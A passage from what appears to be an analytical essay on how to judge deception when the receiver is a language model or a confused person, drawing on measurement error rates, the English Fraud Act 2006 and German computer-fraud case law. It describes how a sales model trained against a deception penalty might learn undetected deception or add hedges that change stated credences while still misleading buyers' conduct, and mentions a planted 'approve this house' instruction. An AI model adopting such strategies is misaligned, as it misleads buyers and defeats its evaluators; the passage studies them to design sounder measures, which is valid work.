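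(0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05.

Suppose the second system is honest equally often but argues more forcefully, so that the reading wrongly flags 20 per cent of its honest conversations. The reading then flags 235 conversations in total, and the same correction gives 17 per cent, which makes the second system look more than three times as deceptive as the first. To catch this, people would have to check a sample of conversations from each system and estimate the error rates separately.

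A system in training adapts to the measure used to judge it. If a sales model is rewarded more when it misleads buyers, training will favour whatever kinds of misleading the penalty misses. A missed deception is therefore worse than a false charge, because training can make it more common. This is a reason to penalise a message when any of several readings finds deception, and to keep at least one reading out of training as an independent test. But false charges can also do harm, because a model penalised whenever a buyer misunderstands an honest remark may learn to say as little as possible.

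For someone protecting receivers, such as a consumer body that issues warnings, a missed deception is also worse than a false alarm, because a warning harms the sender much less than a conviction does. It makes sense to use a credulous reference listener, the some-member rule, or Sobel's notion of damage, which requires no beliefs. But people stop reading warnings when there are too many, and a body that applied the some-member rule strictly would have to issue one about every truthful remark like the one about the coin.

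### What each reading rewards

Senders who know which reading applies will take it into account. The discussion below relies mostly on argument, because few studies have examined how senders respond to different readings of belief.

If a receiver without a coherent posterior can't be deceived, a seller may be safer confusing a buyer than telling her a single lie. Suppose he praises a roof in one email and hints at problems in the next, leaving her with credences that don't fit together. If she accuses him of deceiving her, he can point to her confusion and say that she never had a false belief, and this defence gets stronger the more he confuses her.

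Defendants have used something like this defence in practice. Under the old English law of deception, a prosecutor who charged someone with misusing a payment card had to show that the merchant was deceived. The courts were willing to infer this, reasoning that no merchant would want to be party to a fraud on the card issuer. A defence lawyer recalls in vLex's *The Fraud Act 2006* that the defence commonly responded by cross-examining victims until they agreed that they had given no thought to what the defendant was representing. If the false statement hadn't operated on the victim's mind, the defendant hadn't obtained the goods by deception. These defendants had not created the absence of belief, so this shows only that people will use it when they can. But it would be surprising if nobody ever created it deliberately.

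Comparing the receiver's coherence with the baseline can remove this incentive. If the buyer's credences were reasonably coherent before the emails, or would have been after an honest one, the seller shouldn't benefit from having made them incoherent. Judging the seller by the buyer's choices also works, as long as those choices are still consistent enough to test.

Scoring a receiver's reports gives the sender a different incentive, which is to change what the receiver reports without correcting what it does. A sales model that loses points when buyers state inaccurate credences might learn to end each conversation with "Of course, any roof can have problems." Buyers would then report a credence of 0.5 in "sound" but still buy without an inspection, so their conduct would be as misled as before. Yamin and colleagues found that language models use information in their decisions that they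 leave out of their stated probabilities. This makes such a strategy possible, but it doesn't show that any sender has learned it. The obvious precaution is to score some conversations by what the receiver does, without telling the sender which ones.

If we score only behaviour, we may penalise honest persuasion that goes wrong. Suppose a surveyor inspects a roof carefully, misses a leak and persuades a buyer that the roof is sound. The buyer will act just as if the surveyor had lied. The surveyor intended to influence the purchase, so he meets the condition on intention. He doesn't count as a deceiver only because deception also requires that the sender not believe the false claim. A developer who drops that requirement because nobody can tell what a system believes will penalise honest mistakes along with lies.

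Behavioural scoring also lets a sender plant false beliefs that no decision depends on yet, like the neighbour's belief about the closed bridge. The acceptance reading covers more decisions, but a sender can still avoid a verdict of deception by confining a lie to a single purpose. Under the every-member rule, a sender can avoid that verdict by leaving the receiver's answer to one wording no worse.

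### What the law put in place of a deceived mind

Legislators have already had to choose between these errors, because people began to cheat machines. The older view in English law was that cheating a machine couldn't be deception. Baroness Scotland (2004), a government minister, told the House of Lords that "a machine has no mind and so cannot be 'deceived'". The offence of obtaining services by deception therefore didn't cover someone who entered false details on a website to get data that others paid for. Taking goods or cash from a machine was usually theft anyway, so the gap mattered most for services.

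Section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006* closed the gap by leaving out the receiver's belief. A person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to gain by it, to cause someone else a loss or to expose someone else to a risk of loss. The representation must be untrue or misleading, and the person must know that it is or might be. Under section 2(5), submitting the representation to a machine that handles communications can be enough, even if no human is involved.

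The Home Office's explanatory notes (2006), which are not part of the Act, give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. They say it would be artificial to treat machines differently from, say, a postal system in which a false statement never reaches a human being. They also say that the gain or loss need not happen, and that when someone misuses a credit card it does not matter whether the merchant is deceived, which defeats the cross-examination tactic. The separate offence of obtaining services dishonestly does not require deception either, so it covers someone who climbs over a wall to watch a football match, but the person must obtain the service.

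So Parliament stopped requiring that anyone be deceived, and instead required that the sender make a false representation dishonestly and with the necessary intention. This test is easy to apply to the receivers that cause trouble for the other definitions. If a supplier sends the purchasing office a forged certificate, a court needn't ask whether the office believed anything. Nor does it need to repair Cleo's credences. The true remark about new tiles could qualify too, because a representation can be misleading without being untrue. But deciding whether the remark is misleading still depends on how a listener would take it, so the court may need a reference listener after all.

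The instruction to approve a house is a less clear case. The Act covers representations of fact or law, including representations about someone's state of mind. "Approve this house" doesn't explicitly make such a representation, but it may imply one, for example if the text is falsely presented as coming from the model's owner.

A rule that depends so little on the receiver risks false charges, as defence solicitors said at the time. The London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association complained in its *Law Reform* that the proposals defined criminality more by the perpetrator's intent than by the effect on the victim. That describes the Act fairly, but its dishonesty requirement excludes many of the worrying cases, including the surveyor's honest mistake. The UK Government's *Post-legislative Assessment of the Fraud Act 2006* (2022) concluded that the Act could still cope with rapidly developing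 technology, though the government was assessing its own law.

Germany kept its ordinary fraud offence and added one for computers. In the English translation published by juris, section 263 of the German Criminal Code punishes someone who damages another's assets by "causing or maintaining an error". Section 263a replaces the error with "influencing the result of a data processing operation". The offender can do this by configuring a program incorrectly, using incorrect or incomplete data, using data without authority, or influencing the process in some other unauthorised way. Heinrich (2024), in *Computerbetrug, § 263a StGB*, explains that every element of fraud remains except deception and error, because only humans can err. According to lecture notes from TU Dresden, the influence replaces both the victim's error and the victim's handing over of assets, and the offender must have contributed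 to the result.

The German offence therefore requires an effect on the receiver. It resembles a test of behaviour combined with damage, whereas the English offence could apply even if a machine ignored the false statement completely. If someone sends a purchasing model a forged inspection report and the model rejects the house, the English offence may be complete, but there has been no loss, so under section 263a there is at most an attempt.

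However, "unauthorised" is vague, and the German courts interpret it by asking whether the same conduct would have deceived a person. Safferling (2026) describes two alternatives that the Federal Court of Justice rejected. The first would treat any use of data against the will of the person entitled to it as unauthorised, and the second would require the offender to overcome a safeguard in the computer process.

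The court's reference listener is an imaginary bank clerk. The case note *BGH, Beschl. v. 16.7.2015* reports that this clerk should check only what the cash machine checks. That restriction made a large difference in December 2025, when the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) considered a man who had robbed someone of a bank card and used it for contactless payments without a PIN, including for cigarettes from a machine. For such payments the bank checks only that nobody has blocked the card and that the payment is within the limit. The court held that, because the bank had knowingly given up stronger checks, paying in this way would not tell a clerk that the user was entitled to the card. There was therefore no equivalent of a deception, and so no computer fraud.

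The man had not committed ordinary fraud against the shopkeeper either. The bank guaranteed the payment, so the shopkeeper had no reason to think about who owned the card and made no error about it. The conviction for robbery stood. The same purchase would probably be fraud under the English offence as the Home Office describes it, because the buyer represents that he has authority to use the card and the merchant's state of mind is irrelevant.

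The imaginary clerk is harder to apply to a language model. A cash machine has a short list of checks, so one can describe a clerk who makes the same ones. The purchasing model has no such list, and may question a seller closely in one conversation but accept a vague remark in another. To find out what it checks, one would have to vary the evidence and watch its choices, which is the behavioural procedure.

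Another case shows what a court can do when the receiver is a confused person. An 82-year-old man got into a car with strangers, one of whom said he needed money for presents for his children and to pay off a house. Overwhelmed and intimidated, the man handed over his bank card and PIN, although he didn't want to give the stranger any money. The stranger withdrew €20,000. The BGH ruled in August 2025 that this was not computer fraud, because the man had handed over the card and PIN willingly, even if a deception lay behind it. It could have been ordinary fraud against him, but the trial court hadn't established what he was thinking when he did so. The judges sent the case back and said that if a new trial couldn't establish this either, the court would have to consider attempted fraud.

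That seems a good model for blaming a sender whose receiver had no clear belief. A court that can't reconstruct the receiver's state of mind can judge the sender by what he was trying to do, without inventing a belief for the receiver or clearing the sender merely because the receiver was confused. It can also say openly that it has not found a completed deception.

### Reporting the verdict

Someone who publishes a verdict should give enough detail for others to see what it depends on. For the purchasing model and the remark about the tiles, the report would contain:

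1. The receiver: the model in conversations that include the seller's remark, not the trained model as a whole.
2. The reading: behavioural, applied to buying without an inspection.
3. The baseline: the same conversation with a neutral remark.
4. The threshold: a score of at least 0.8, which the researcher chose before seeing the results. The model scored 0.92 after the remark and 0.38 at baseline.
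5. The elicitation: 200 runs of each version, with fresh reasoning each time and the same options in every run.
6. Changes of reading: the verdict survives a change to a repaired posterior or to the every-member rule. It does not survive a change to the naive listener, to a threshold of 0.85 for every member, or to acceptance across decisions.

"The seller deceived the model into buying without an inspection" is a fair summary of these results. "The seller deceived the model about the roof" is a stronger claim, and a report that makes it should also tell the reader that two decisions about the same roof conflicted.

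Before seeing any results, the researcher should choose the main reading and list the others they intend to try. Otherwise, with four readings and several possible thresholds, anyone who wants a particular verdict can probably find a combination that gives it. If the main reading gives no verdict, as in example B, the report should say so clearly enough that a sender cannot quote the result as a finding of "not deceived".
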